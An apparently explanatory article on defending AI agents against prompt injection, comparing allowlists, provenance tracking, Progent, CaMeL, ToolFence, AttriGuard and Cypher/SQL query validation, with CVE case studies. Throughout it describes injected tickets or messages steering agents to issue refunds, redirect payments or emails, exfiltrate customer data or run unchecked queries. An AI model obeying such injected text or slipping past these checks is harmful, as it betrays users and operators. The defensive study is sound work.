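Multiplication represents a join, and addition represents combining rows. A rule can then count the contributors or test their properties. One of the paper's rules removes any result based on fewer than three people if the user has only public access. Another allows a user account's status to change only from "Created" to "Verified". This would stop an injection from skipping a step in an approval process.

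They also propose a rule against prompt injection. Every table gets a column called `sanitized`, which is false for anything that users or agents write until someone, or some program, has checked it. For a table T, the rule is:

```
POLICY OVER T
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

FlowGuard rewrites a query before it runs so that the database drops any result row that unchecked data contributed to, and the agent never reads that row. In tests with a single rule, this added almost no time to most standard business queries. Methods that first record the full origin of every row took at least ten times as long.

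Summers and colleagues measured only speed, not whether the rule stops injections. The rule's value depends on the check that sets `sanitized` to true, and they mention user validation and pattern matching as possible checks. Miggo's calendar invitation read like an ordinary request, and a pattern could easily miss text like that. A person could read every ticket first, but then the support assistant would save much less work. Without a good check, the assistant would see either no new tickets or the attacker's along with the rest.

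FlowGuard also checks each query separately, and Summers and colleagues say that rules covering a series of queries remain unfinished work. In Wang and colleagues' tax example, a user learns one person's tax by subtracting one total from another. The three-person minimum would allow both totals, because each covers many taxpayers.

### Attacks that stay within the granted rights

Suppose the support company gives its assistant a refund tool with a limit of £50. An attacker claims in a ticket that a manager has already approved a £40 refund. The worker and the tool are both allowed to issue refunds, and the amount is under the limit. If the model issues the refund on the basis of the ticket, every permission check passes and the company loses £40. A lower limit would reduce the loss, but it would also block genuine refunds.

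Read permissions can also let an agent infer data it isn't allowed to read. Fei and Yang give the example of a role that can't read salaries but can read hourly wages and hours worked. An agent with that role can calculate the salaries by multiplying the two, and their benchmark wouldn't count the query as a violation.

Surapani and colleagues trace much of this problem to how people assign work to agents. A request such as "triage these tickets" gives a goal but not the acceptable actions, so the model has to infer them. They describe an "authorization envelope", a record attached to the task that lists the permitted operations, objects and recipients, how long the permission lasts, and how far the agent may delegate it. An envelope for a ticket summary would not permit refunds, so the £40 call would fail even though the worker is entitled to make it.

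No widely adopted format yet exists for describing tasks in a way that other services can enforce. Someone also has to write each task description. Few workers would fill in a form before every question, and if a model writes the description instead, it has to finish before it reads any retrieved text. Even then, a worker who asks the assistant to "deal with" the morning's tickets may well want it to issue refunds, so the description would have to allow them.

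## How does an allowlist of tool calls work, and what does it miss?

An allowlist names the tool calls the host software may run, and the host refuses all others. The check depends only on whether the list permits the call the attacker wants, however persuasive his text was.

A denylist names the forbidden calls and permits the rest. MS-Agent, an agent framework from ModelScope, shows why this is weaker than an allowlist. One of its tools runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and MS-Agent checked each command against text patterns for unsafe ones. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned that crafted input could evade the default denylist, so an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent run unintended commands. OSV's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026) lists version 1.6.0rc1 and earlier as affected. It scores the flaw 6.5 out of 10, assuming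 a low impact on confidentiality and integrity, which is hard to reconcile with a flaw that lets an attacker run any command.

The same harmful command can usually be written in many ways, and a denylist has to cover all of them. If an allowlist leaves out a legitimate call, the usual result is that the call is refused and a user complains.

### Four versions of one allowlist

Suppose the support company's host software also has a refund tool, which other programs use. The simplest allowlist for the support assistant contains only tool names:

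```
allow search_tickets
allow run_cypher
allow send_email
```

The allowlist blocks a refund if a ticket contains instructions to issue one, because the refund tool isn't on it. It doesn't stop the theft of the customer list, because that attack uses only allowed tools.

The next version adds conditions on the arguments. Say workers use the assistant to email only their colleagues, and the company has replaced `run_cypher` with a tool that looks up one ticket's status:

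```
allow search_tickets
allow ticket_status   when id is a whole number
allow send_email      when to ends in "@support.example"
```

Now the assistant can't query the customer list or address an email to the attacker. But the conditions have to cover every argument. If `send_email` also accepts a `cc` argument, an injection can put the attacker's address there. The AWS web-request tool had this kind of gap because it checked the hostname but let the model choose the proxy. A strict host refuses any call with an argument that no rule covers.

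The condition on `to` also stops working once the assistant has to write to customers, whose addresses can be at any domain. The company could instead write a new list for each request. If a worker asks for a summary of the morning's tickets, the list for that request needs one line:

```
allow search_tickets   when filed = today
```

This is least privilege applied to one request, and it stops most cross-tool hijacking.

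Then the worker asks the assistant to email the customer who filed ticket 4812 and say that the fault is fixed. The list for this request has to allow `send_email`, and the worker hasn't given an address. An attacker may have added a comment to the ticket claiming that the customer's address has changed. To stop the assistant from using that address, the list has to say where the recipient must come from:

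```
allow get_customer   when ticket = 4812
allow send_email     once, when to = the email field returned by get_customer
```

An address from the comment fails this check even though the tool is correct and the message may be exactly what the worker wanted. The host can apply the rule only if it records argument provenance, meaning which source supplied each value. An attacker who can edit the source named in the check, in this case the customer's record, can still get his address through.

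### An approved command with a different effect

Coding agents often have an allowlist of shell commands that they may run without asking. Cursor had one, and the environment-variable attack described earlier got around it. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), versions before 2.3 let the built-in commands that change those variables run even if they weren't on the list and the user hadn't approved them. Tenable lists the flaw's severity as 9.2 out of 10.

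The allowlist failed partly because it didn't cover every command, a failure of complete mediation. Cursor also judged a trusted command by its text, although the command's effect depended on settings stored elsewhere as well. MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) therefore classifies the flaw partly as external control of a system or configuration setting.

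Checking every command would close the first gap. The second gap is more general. An agent allowed to edit a project's files and run its tests can put harmful code in a test file, then run it with an approved command. An allowlist that checks each call separately would allow both steps.

### Progent: a policy written for each request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the allowlist, so that nobody has to write one by hand before every question. Each rule in a Progent policy allows or forbids one tool, subject to conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum number or a text pattern. The host applies "forbid" rules first and refuses any call that no rule allows. By default, it returns an error that gives the reason and repeats the user's task, so that the agent can carry on.

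The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the tool definitions, before the agent has retrieved anything, so the policy can be too narrow. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of the user's recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the agent also needs permission to read emails and post to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an injection asking the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which means that both the useful and the harmful requests for permissions come from retrieved text.

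Progent lets the model propose changes to the policy as it learns more, but ordinary code decides which changes can take effect immediately. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, checks whether P′ allows any call that P refuses. If it does, the change is an expansion, such as adding permission to post to Slack, and needs approval. Restricting those posts to the user's own account is a narrowing, so it takes effect immediately. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow between approvals.

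With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first policy, without updates, reduced it to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from a list written before the agent read any hostile text. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another collection of simulated attacks, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining successful attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those the task needed. Shi and colleagues report little change in utility on either benchmark.

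These tests approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results may lead Progent to loosen its own policy. The solver can detect a loosened policy but can't determine whether the task needs the extra permission, so the objection holds whenever nobody reviews the expansions.

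Narrowing the policy can also be unsafe, because the solver compares sets of calls and ignores where the values in them came from. In the Slack example, the policy at first allows messages to anyone, then narrows to the account name that a lookup returns. If an attacker could alter the lookup's result, the policy would narrow to the attacker's account without anyone's approval.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

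CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does keep track of where values came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes a design with two language models. A planner reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads retrieved text and extracts values from it, but has no tools. For the email to the customer, a simplified program might look like this:

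```
ticket  = get_ticket(4812)
address = extract("the customer's email address", ticket)
send_email(to=address, body="The fault is fixed.")
```

The planner writes all three lines before either model sees the ticket. Because the planner never reads the comments in the ticket, a comment can't add a fourth line that fetches the customer list (cross-tool hijacking). But a comment could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, which the third line would then use (within-tool hijacking).

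To deal with that, the interpreter that runs the program tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks those tags against a security policy before each tool call. In this example, `address` would carry a tag showing that it came from the ticket's text, and a policy could require recipients to come from the worker or the customer database. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) lists a changed recipient among the attacks that CaMeL blocks. The tags make finer distinctions than a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited outside connections. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected prompt can still send sensitive data in a plausible message.

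Researchers disagree about how much this protection reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks while keeping task performance comparable. Two groups with competing systems also found that it stopped the attacks, but they measured large drops in task performance. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that when no attack was under way, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 57.6% of tasks without CaMeL and 38.0% with it. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) found a drop from 66.3% to 43.1% on Qwen3-max.

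Some loss is plausible, since a planner that can't read the ticket can't write a program for "do whatever the customer in ticket 4812 needs". The size of the loss is less certain, because both groups had an interest in showing that their own systems did better. Their measurements may also not be independent, since their AgentDojo averages for CaMeL on Llama 3.3 70B agree to within 0.2 percentage points even though the groups describe different sets of attacks.

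### ToolFence: permission for one payment

Li and colleagues built ToolFence around attacks in which only an argument changes. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill. While working, the agent also reads a message from another source that gives a different account. The model could then propose either of these calls:

```
send_money(recipient="BillPay", amount=100)
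send_money(recipient="Mallory", amount=100)
```

An allowlist of tool names would allow both payments, and so would a limit on the amount. ToolFence refuses the payment to Mallory because that name didn't come from the bill.

It starts with the authenticated request, meaning one that the host knows came from the user. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, an isolated language model turns the request into a set of capabilities. Each capability covers one tool and one kind of effect, such as reading, communicating or moving money, and usually limits the number of uses. It also sets one of three conditions for each argument:

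- The argument must equal a value in the user's request or in a record that the host trusts.
- The argument must come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool, during the current session.
- The agent may choose the argument freely, because nothing sensitive depends on it.

For the bill, the capability would look roughly like this:

```
send_money, once
  amount:     100, from the request
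  recipient:  the payee field of the bill the user named
```

The isolated model works from a list of tools that the operator has reviewed, not from descriptions that outside firms supply, so a hostile description can't create a capability. The host also replaces the model's labels for what each tool does with labels from the reviewed list, so an attacker gains nothing if the model mislabels a payment as a harmless read.

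When the agent proposes a call, a deterministic monitor checks it against the capabilities. The monitor is ordinary code and gives the same answer every time. Li and colleagues describe it as a guarded coloured Petri net. A Petri net represents a process as tokens in various places, and a step can happen only if the right tokens are present. "Coloured" means that the tokens carry data, and a "guard" is a further condition on the step. In ToolFence each capability is a token, and a call can go ahead only if all of this is true:

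```
the task has reached the right stage
AND the tool and its effect match the capability
AND every argument meets its condition
AND the capability has a use left
```

Tool results are stored separately as evidence. They can supply a value that a capability requires, such as the payee in the bill, but they can't create a capability, so the message about Mallory doesn't change what the agent may do. The monitor also reserves the single permitted payment before sending it, so an injection can't get the agent to pay BillPay twice.

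The first set of capabilities may leave out a step that the task needs. For instance, a user asks the agent to reply to an email with a named file attached, and the agent has to search a cloud drive for the file. The monitor refuses the search and passes the proposal to an isolated reviewer, another language model, which decides whether the user's request requires it. If the reviewer approves, the host adds a capability for those exact arguments. The agent must then propose the search again, and the monitor checks it like any other call. ToolFence keeps the general form of an approved capability, without the values, so it doesn't have to consult the reviewer for every similar case.

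### What ToolFence stopped

Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with other defences on four benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Qwen3-max. AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, works without an allowlist.

| Benchmark | Where the attack comes from | No defence | CaMeL | AttriGuard | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Retrieved text | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
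| ASB | Retrieved text and the agent's memory | 40.2 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 4.2 |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 6.1 |
| AgentLAB | Several records that the agent reads over a long task | 76.3 | 35.2 | 38.1 | 29.4 |

On AgentDojo, with no attack under way, the agent completed 64.3% of tasks with ToolFence, slightly fewer than the 66.3% it completed without a defence. In a subset of 200 AgentDojo runs, the average time was 6.3 seconds with no defence, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence (1.63 times as long) and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL (12.95 times as long). Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's delay to repeated calls to its language models for generating and running code.

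The zero on AgentDojo was measured against attacks prepared in advance. Someone who knew how ToolFence worked could try to influence the reviewer, and the AgentLAB results suggest this might succeed. AgentLAB attacks spread an instruction over several records so that the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the job. As a result, the reviewer sometimes approved overly broad capabilities, and more than a quarter of the attacks got through.

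The researchers also removed parts of ToolFence one at a time, using Llama 3.3 70B on ASB:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4 | 40.1 | 1.0× |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1 | 44.3 | 1.8× |
| No checks on sensitive arguments | 24.0 | 45.0 | 1.7× |
| No reviewer for missing permissions | 4.8 | 35.8 | 1.5× |
| A language model judges every call instead | 7.0 | 42.0 | 3.6× |

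Almost five times as many attacks succeeded without the argument checks. Removing the reviewer left security about the same, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no defence, because the monitor kept blocking necessary steps.

A separate test used 551 proposed calls, 285 of them unauthorised. Checking only the tool let through 254 of the 285. Also checking where arguments came from reduced this to 231, then checking the stage of the task reduced it to 118, and limiting the number of uses reduced it to five. The check on argument sources blocked few extra calls mostly because of what the test contained. The researchers had added many calls that came at the wrong stage or repeated an earlier one, but only 23 of the calls that passed the tool check had an argument from the wrong source.

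All five calls that passed every check came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. ToolFence couldn't have caught this by checking provenance, because the number came from the user, who had been deceived before typing the request.

### Who approves a missing step?

An allowlist drawn up before the work starts will sometimes leave out a legitimate step, and then a person or a program has to decide whether to add it. Asking the user runs into the problem Supabase warned about, often called approval fatigue. Li and colleagues write that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, citing a March 2026 Anthropic post about Claude Code.

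In Progent's AgentDojo tests, no attack succeeded when a person carefully reviewed the first policy and every expansion, and 1.0% succeeded when the software approved everything. Careless approval made little difference in these tests because the model that updates the policy seldom proposed a permission that the attacker could use. A careless user is therefore relying on a language model's judgement, since the solver protects only users who sometimes refuse an expansion. Shi and colleagues also tested an attack aimed at users' mistakes, and report that Progent still reduced its success substantially.

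A better approach is to ask the user less often. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so asking only about those would produce far fewer prompts than asking before every call. The content of the prompt probably matters too. "Allow send_money?" gives the user no reason to hesitate over a payment they requested, but a warning that the payee doesn't match the bill shows them what to check.

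### Did the retrieved text cause the call?

AttriGuard has no list of permitted calls to maintain. It tries to find out whether the model proposed a call because of the user's request or because of something it read. He and colleagues define the "control effect" of retrieved text on a call c as

```
CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)
```

Here p(c) is the probability that the model proposes c after reading the text as it stands, and p₀(c) is the probability if the text could still supply facts but couldn't steer the model. Suppose the model would email out the customer list 90% of the time after reading the attacker's ticket, but only 0.9% of the time if the ticket couldn't steer it. The first probability is 100 times the second, so CE is log 100, or about 4.6, and the ticket is the likely cause. If the worker had asked for the email, both probabilities would be high and CE would be close to zero.

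Commercial models don't generally reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard estimates the effect by having the model choose twice:

1. The agent's model proposes a call as usual.
2. Another language model rewrites the retrieved text to make it less commanding. It turns structured data into plain sentences, and turns an order into a statement that the text contains an order. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.
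3. The agent's model chooses again, with the same record of earlier actions but the rewritten text.
4. If the same call appears in both runs, the host executes it. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task.
5. If the call fails, the host returns an empty result with a warning and the agent continues.

The rewritten text is used only for the comparison, because rewriting can lose details that a tool needs. When a GPT-4.1-mini agent worked from the rewritten text alone, its utility without an attack fell from 70.6% to 61.8%.

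No attack in the fixed AgentDojo set succeeded against AttriGuard on any of the four models tested, but tasks took roughly three times as long as with no defence. AttriGuard's developers, He and colleagues, don't claim that it is secure by design, since the agent still reads hostile text and language models do the rewriting and some of the judging. They therefore tested it against an attacker who knew the defence, saw which calls it blocked and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% on Llama 3.3 70B. PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to remove injected instructions, had stopped every fixed attack on the same cases, but the adaptive attacker succeeded against it in 29.5% and 41.0% of them respectively.

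AttriGuard isn't meant for tasks in which the user asks the agent to follow instructions in the text. If the user says "complete the to-do list in this file", anyone who can edit the file can add an item, and it will look like part of the job. He et al. left such tasks out of their tests. Progent's example of Alice's to-do list is one of them, so the tests omit something that people may well ask agents to do.

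### When legitimate work depends on retrieved text

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues raised a broader objection to causal checks in *Influence Is Not Authority* (August 2026). They point out that a user can authorise an action without supplying every detail. Someone who asks an agent to send money to Alice may not know her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The tool's result has a large influence on the transfer because the transfer can't happen without it, but the user chose the recipient. A check that measures influence may treat this transfer much like an attack.

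To test this, the researchers built 24 cases, each with two versions. The user's permission, the action and its effect stayed the same, but the same needed value came from the user in one version and from a legitimate tool in the other. They scored each action by how much support it had from the user's request compared with untrusted text, using their own reconstruction of another causal defence, CausalArmor, whose code wasn't available to them.

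All 24 actions looked more like attacks when the value came from the tool instead of the user, whether Llama or Gemma was used for scoring. On Llama, this change moved the score by 1.18 on average. Replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice, moved it by a further 0.53. The score therefore responded more strongly to an ordinary lookup than to the attack. No threshold cleanly separated authorised from unauthorised actions. A threshold that raised no alarms on authorised actions caught 25% of the unauthorised ones on Llama and 37.5% on Gemma.

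AttriGuard should be less exposed to this problem, because its rewritten text keeps the facts and removes only the pressure to act. Ahad and colleagues tested it separately and found that it blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. That difference could be chance, but a useful guard should block far more unauthorised calls than authorised ones. The failure came mostly from which calls reached the language-model judge. The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls that reached it and 66% of the authorised ones. But AttriGuard let 57.5% of the unauthorised calls through without sending them to the judge, because the second run had produced exactly the same calls.

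These were constructed cases, and AttriGuard did better when agents ran freely on 14 natural tasks. When text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and two of 70 with it. The researchers had predicted that conflicting text would make users lose more of their authorised outcomes to AttriGuard, but the opposite happened. The agent went on to complete the authorised action after 12 of the 13 blocks of unauthorised calls, but after none of the nine blocks of authorised calls.

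A provenance rule avoids the difficulty with Alice's account number because it can specify the banking tool's lookup as the proper source. But someone has to know in advance that the lookup is trustworthy. A causal check works without that information, which is part of its appeal.

The live runs also revealed a flaw in the tested version of AttriGuard. After it blocked every call in a step, it could let the agent's next calls run unchecked. This happened to 18 of 168 sensitive calls, and two of the 18 produced the unauthorised outcome.

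## How can a generated query be checked before it runs, and how well do the checks work?

If the support company keeps its general `run_cypher` tool, the host software can still inspect each query before the database runs it. This check is called query validation.

The table shows how six kinds of check would treat the three queries from the support example, assuming the assistant's job is to answer questions about tickets.

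| Check | A: status of ticket 4812 | B: delete every node | C: every customer's email address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the text for forbidden words | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| Parse the query and permit only read clauses | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| Ask the database's planner whether the query writes | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| Permit only listed labels and properties | Allows | Blocks, if every node needs a label | Blocks, if the list omits email addresses |
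| Limit the estimated cost | Allows | Depends on the limit | Depends on the limit |
| Offer only fixed query templates | Allows, if a template exists | No such template | No such template |

Query C is the difficult case because it is valid Cypher, changes nothing, and might be something a worker needs, for instance to warn every customer about an outage. The first three checks allow it, and a product's "read-only mode" is often one of those three.

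### Searching the text for forbidden words

The simplest check searches the query for words such as `DELETE`, `CREATE` and `SET`, usually with regular expressions (patterns that describe text). It is very fast and would block query B.

A keyword filter would block a harmless search for tickets containing the phrase "delete my account", because it matches the word "delete" both in commands and in quoted text. It can also make the more serious error of allowing a harmful query. Such a query may contain none of the listed words, particularly if it calls a stored procedure that performs the harmful operation.

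The Neo4j Labs connector for agents had a read-only mode that relied on a regular-expression check, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-35402*. Certain APOC procedures got past the check, so a supposedly read-only connector could change data or make the server fetch an outside address. Version 0.6.0 made the checks stricter, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2626* (2026) warns that only limiting the permissions of the connector's database login can guarantee what it does.

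### Parsing the query

A parser turns a query into a syntax tree, which records its parts and how they fit together. A simplified tree for query B looks like this:

```
query
  MATCH    a node called n, with no label
  DELETE   n, along with its relationships
```

The checking program goes through the tree and compares each clause with a list of allowed clauses, such as `MATCH`, `WHERE` and `RETURN`. It blocks query B because `DELETE` isn't on the list. It allows the search for "delete my account" because that phrase appears in the tree as a quoted value. Because the check is an allowlist, if a later version of Cypher adds another way to change data, the program will block it until somebody approves it.

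The checking program usually has its own parser, which may interpret a query differently from the database. If the parser's grammar is out of date, it will reject valid queries that use newer syntax.

A more dangerous problem is that a permitted clause can call a function or procedure, and the tree shows only the name of what is called. According to source code on docs.rs, a documentation site for Rust, one Cypher library's read-only check finds writes hidden inside subqueries but doesn't classify procedure calls, because whether a procedure writes depends on the procedures registered with the system. Developers who can supply that information have to use a second version of the check.

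### Langroid's allowlist and the denylist beside it

Langroid, an open-source framework for building agents, shows how much can go wrong with permitted statements. Its SQL agent has a model write a query, runs the query and returns the resulting rows to the model. Before version 0.63.0, the agent ran any SQL the model produced.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25879* (2026) describes how an attacker could consequently take control of the database server with a prompt injection, either by typing it or by planting it in data that the agent would read. This was possible if the agent's database account was allowed to use features, present in several databases, that run operating-system commands or read and write files.

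In its May 2026 repair, Langroid began to parse each query and permit only `SELECT` statements, which read data. It also began to search the query text for 17 patterns describing dangerous features. This search was necessary because a `SELECT` statement can call functions, and some PostgreSQL functions read files from the server's disk. Developers who trusted their users could switch both checks off.

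OSV's *GHSA-pmch-g965-grmr* (2026) reported in July that the denylist named several of PostgreSQL's file-reading functions but left out others with similar names. The person who found the gap tried five queries on a temporary database, using Langroid's default settings. All five passed both checks, and one returned the contents of a test file. The test didn't involve a language model. It is still a fair test because the check depends only on the query, but it doesn't show how often a model would write such a query.

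The same advisory proposed either widening the text patterns or looking for function names in the syntax tree. The second option is harder to evade by changing how a query is written. According to the advisory, wider patterns were enough to close the immediate gap. Langroid's maintainers added the missing functions to the text check.

Four days after that advisory appeared, GitLab's *CVE-2026-54760* (2026) showed that the new pattern was too narrow as well. PostgreSQL lets the same function call be written in several ways, and the pattern matched only some of them. The others parsed as `SELECT` statements, so they also passed the allowlist.

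By version 0.65.3, the SQL agent also checked function names in the syntax tree, but the Cypher agent in the same framework had no checks. The person who reported this searched both agents' source files for the name of the validation function and found many uses in the SQL agent's code and none in the Cypher agent's. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2576* (2026), the Cypher agent searched write queries for words such as `CREATE` and `MERGE`, but only to record that a database now existed. It would have run query B. If its account had access to APOC or administrative procedures, an attacker might also have reached the server's files and operating system.

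| Publication in 2026 | Flaw | Checks in place | What got through | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May | CVE-2026-25879 | None | Any SQL | 0.63.0 |
| 2 July | CVE-2026-50180 | `SELECT` only, plus text patterns | File-reading functions that the patterns omitted | 0.64.0 |
| 6 July | CVE-2026-54760 | The same, with the omitted functions added | The same functions, written differently | 0.65.1 |
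| By 10 July | CVE-2026-55615 | None in the Cypher agent | Any Cypher | 0.65.5 |

MITRE's *CVE-2026-54760* (2026) and *CVE-2026-55615* (2026) both include assessments dated 10 July by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. For each flaw, CISA noted that a demonstration existed and that attackers could automate the attack. The assessments are little evidence of whether anyone used the flaws after that date.

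The statement allowlist worked as designed throughout and let through only `SELECT` queries, but a `SELECT` can also read files from the server. An allowlist of functions would have been more consistent. It could permit counting, summing and date arithmetic, and it would block PostgreSQL's file-reading functions without anyone having to list them. Somebody would have to add each function that analysts need, but that would probably be less trouble than four security releases.

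Langroid's Cypher fix still relies partly on a denylist. According to the maintainer, the agent's read tool now accepts only read queries, and both its tools reject `LOAD CSV` and procedures with names in the `apoc`, `dbms` and `db` families, unless the developer opts out. A company's own procedure would probably have a name outside those families and might pass. Langroid's agent for ArangoDB, another database, has a broader rule that rejects all user-defined functions.

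The Cypher agent also has a tool for changing the graph. The maintainer mentions no ban on deletion in that tool, so an injection could presumably still use it to send query B. The maintainer recommends giving the agent a database role with as few privileges as possible.

### Asking the database's planner

A developer can put `EXPLAIN` in front of a query to get Neo4j's plan for it without running it. The response includes a query type: `r` for reading, `w` for writing, `rw` for both, or `s` for changes to the schema. Because Neo4j parses the query itself, this check avoids disagreements between two parsers.

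Neo4j added such a check to neo4j-graphrag, its Python library for retrieval from graphs. The library has a text-to-Cypher component, and in versions up to 1.15.0 it ran the model's query directly, according to the security company Aikido. An injection could therefore lead it to delete data. Aikido lists version 1.16.0 as the first with the repair. Neo4j's source code for the component now does the following, in simplified form:

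```
type = query type reported by EXPLAIN for the model's query
if type is not "r":
    refuse, and report an error
otherwise:
    run the query
```

Query B produces an error, while queries A and C both run.

The component also sends the query in read mode, which may stop a write that the first check misclassified. A developer in the Neo4j forum thread *Does Neomodel use read_transaction when running db.cypher_query()?* tried to create a node in read mode, and the database rejected the write.

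Neo4j's official server for the Model Context Protocol similarly checks queries by sending an extra request to the database. According to Neo4j's *Tools*, the server's `read-cypher` tool rejects writes, schema changes and administrative commands, including harmless ones that list users or databases. It also rejects `PROFILE`, which runs a query to measure its performance, even when the query only reads data.

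However, the server also offers a `write-cypher` tool by default. If `read-cypher` rejects query B, the model can send it to `write-cypher` instead. Neo4j recommends using the write tool only in development environments, and an operator can remove it by turning on read-only mode. Individual requests can restrict the tools further but can't restore any that the operator removed.

#### How Neo4j classifies LOAD CSV and procedures

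A query that only reads the graph can still use `LOAD CSV` to send data to an outside server. The documentation for `read-cypher` doesn't list `LOAD CSV` among the rejected operations. The clause changes nothing in the graph, so Neo4j probably classifies a query that only loads and returns rows as a read. An administrator can check by running `EXPLAIN` on a harmless example and looking at the query type. Until then, it is safer to assume `LOAD CSV` passes and to remove the load privilege from the assistant's account.

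Neo4j relies on developers to declare a mode for each procedure they write. Its documentation lists four modes: READ, WRITE, SCHEMA and DBMS. READ is the default. The modes describe a procedure's effect on the database, so a developer can correctly declare READ for a procedure that downloads a web page or opens a file. A query that calls such a procedure may then pass a read-only check.

Declarations can also cause false alarms. In *Facing Issues Executing spatial.intersects with Write Permissions in Neo4j-GraphQL*, the forum user sgs97 wanted to find places that overlap a given area. Neo4j refused to run the search in read mode because the procedure required write permission, although the user did not want to change anything.

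### Listing the permitted data

To block query C, a check needs to know which data the assistant may read. For questions about tickets, the company might use this list:

```
Ticket:     id, status, text
Customer:   name
FILED:      from Customer to Ticket
```

Query A stays within the allowlist. Query C requests `email`, so the program refuses it. Query B contains no label, and the program must refuse it for that reason, because a read query with the same pattern could otherwise return every node in the graph.

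A query can also reach a property without naming it. If a query ends with `RETURN c`, where `c` is a customer, the database returns the whole node, including the email address. A label can be passed as a parameter, so the program won't find it in the query's text. APOC procedures that run whole queries are harder still to check, because the inner query can appear as quoted text in a procedure call. Neo4j's documentation includes a read-only procedure of this kind. The only safe course is to refuse any query if the program can't work out all the labels and properties it uses, which will block some legitimate queries.

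A database role avoids most of these difficulties. If the assistant's account can't read `Customer.email`, the database withholds the address however the query refers to it. But a role usually stays the same between questions, whereas the host can choose a different allowlist for each one. A worker who is allowed to see email addresses doesn't need them to find out whether ticket 4812 is open. The allowlist is therefore most useful as a restriction on top of the role.

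Ranganath and Raghavendra (2026), in *PIPE-Cypher*, combined several of these checks. Their system generates practice questions and Cypher queries from an organisation's own graph, so that the organisation can test text-to-Cypher models on its own data. It has a model write thousands of queries and runs them on a live database, which makes accidental writes a real concern. Each query has to get through these stages:

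1. The system rejects queries containing words for writes or administrative commands.
2. It checks the labels, relationship types and properties against the graph's schema. It also checks that relationships point the right way and that certain values, such as categories, actually occur in the graph.
3. It runs the query with a read-only login, in a session that permits only reading.

Ranganath and Raghavendra describe the word search as only the first safety check, so a write that it missed would still have to get past the database. Their system also avoids several features that are hard to check, including `CALL`, `UNION` and relationships with no stated direction, which they acknowledge excludes some of the Cypher that companies use in practice. This limit matters more when a support worker is waiting for an answer to a particular question than when a program is generating practice questions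 and can replace a difficult query with another.

The tests don't show whether the read-only check would stop an attack. In one comparison, a model generated 422 queries for a financial graph and 2,000 for a social network without the usual constraints. The reported pass rate for the read-only check was 100% on both, but the model had no reason to delete anything and apparently never tried. It often got the schema wrong, and only 59.9% of its social-network queries passed the schema check.

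### What CYGNET caught and what it missed

The most detailed test of Cypher checks comes from Tomczak, who built a validation program called CYGNET. It applies four checks in turn, starting with the fastest:

1. Regular expressions pick out the labels, relationship types and properties and compare them with the schema.
2. A parser builds a syntax tree, which allows more thorough checks on names, types of value and constraints.
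3. `EXPLAIN` asks Neo4j to plan the query.
4. A second Neo4j server runs the query on a "mirror graph" and then undoes any changes.

The mirror graph has the same labels, relationship types and constraints as the real one, but only one invented node for each label. Running a query there reveals errors that planning misses, such as a call to a procedure that doesn't exist. The whole process takes a median of 5.6 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a language model needs.

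Tomczak knew of no public collection of Cypher queries labelled by type of structural error, so he used templates to generate 1,135 queries for nine graphs. He deliberately put mistakes into 363 of them.

| Mistake | Queries | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Broken syntax | 63 | 100% |
| Violated constraint, such as a duplicate of a unique value | 41 | 100% |
| Label or relationship type that doesn't exist | 18 | 100% |
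| Wrong label or relationship type in a path, with labels at both ends | 88 | 100% |
| Wrong label in a query without relationships | 48 | 48% |
| Wrong label or relationship type in a path, with one end unlabelled | 42 | 0% |
| Wrong property that also exists on the same label | 63 | 0% |

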